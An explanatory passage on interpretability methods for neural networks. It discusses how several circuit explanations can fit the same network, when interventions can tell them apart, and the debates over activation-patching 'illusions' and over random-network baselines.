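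According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a deeper problem is that several explanations can fit the same network equally well. No random control can fix this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, and many circuits reproduced the same behaviour. Further interventions can sometimes distinguish between them. Suppose components A and B of an OR network both copy the input. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components gives the right answer under every such intervention.

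The paper answers the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics, by arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies. A related dispute is about whether a test can be too strict. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that patching part of an activation can create an illusion of understanding by changing the output through a normally dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under their definition. Comparison with random networks can also be too strict if a researcher dismisses every finding that fails to beat them. A layer that preserves part-of-speech information no better than random weights would still contain that information, and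 later layers may depend on it.
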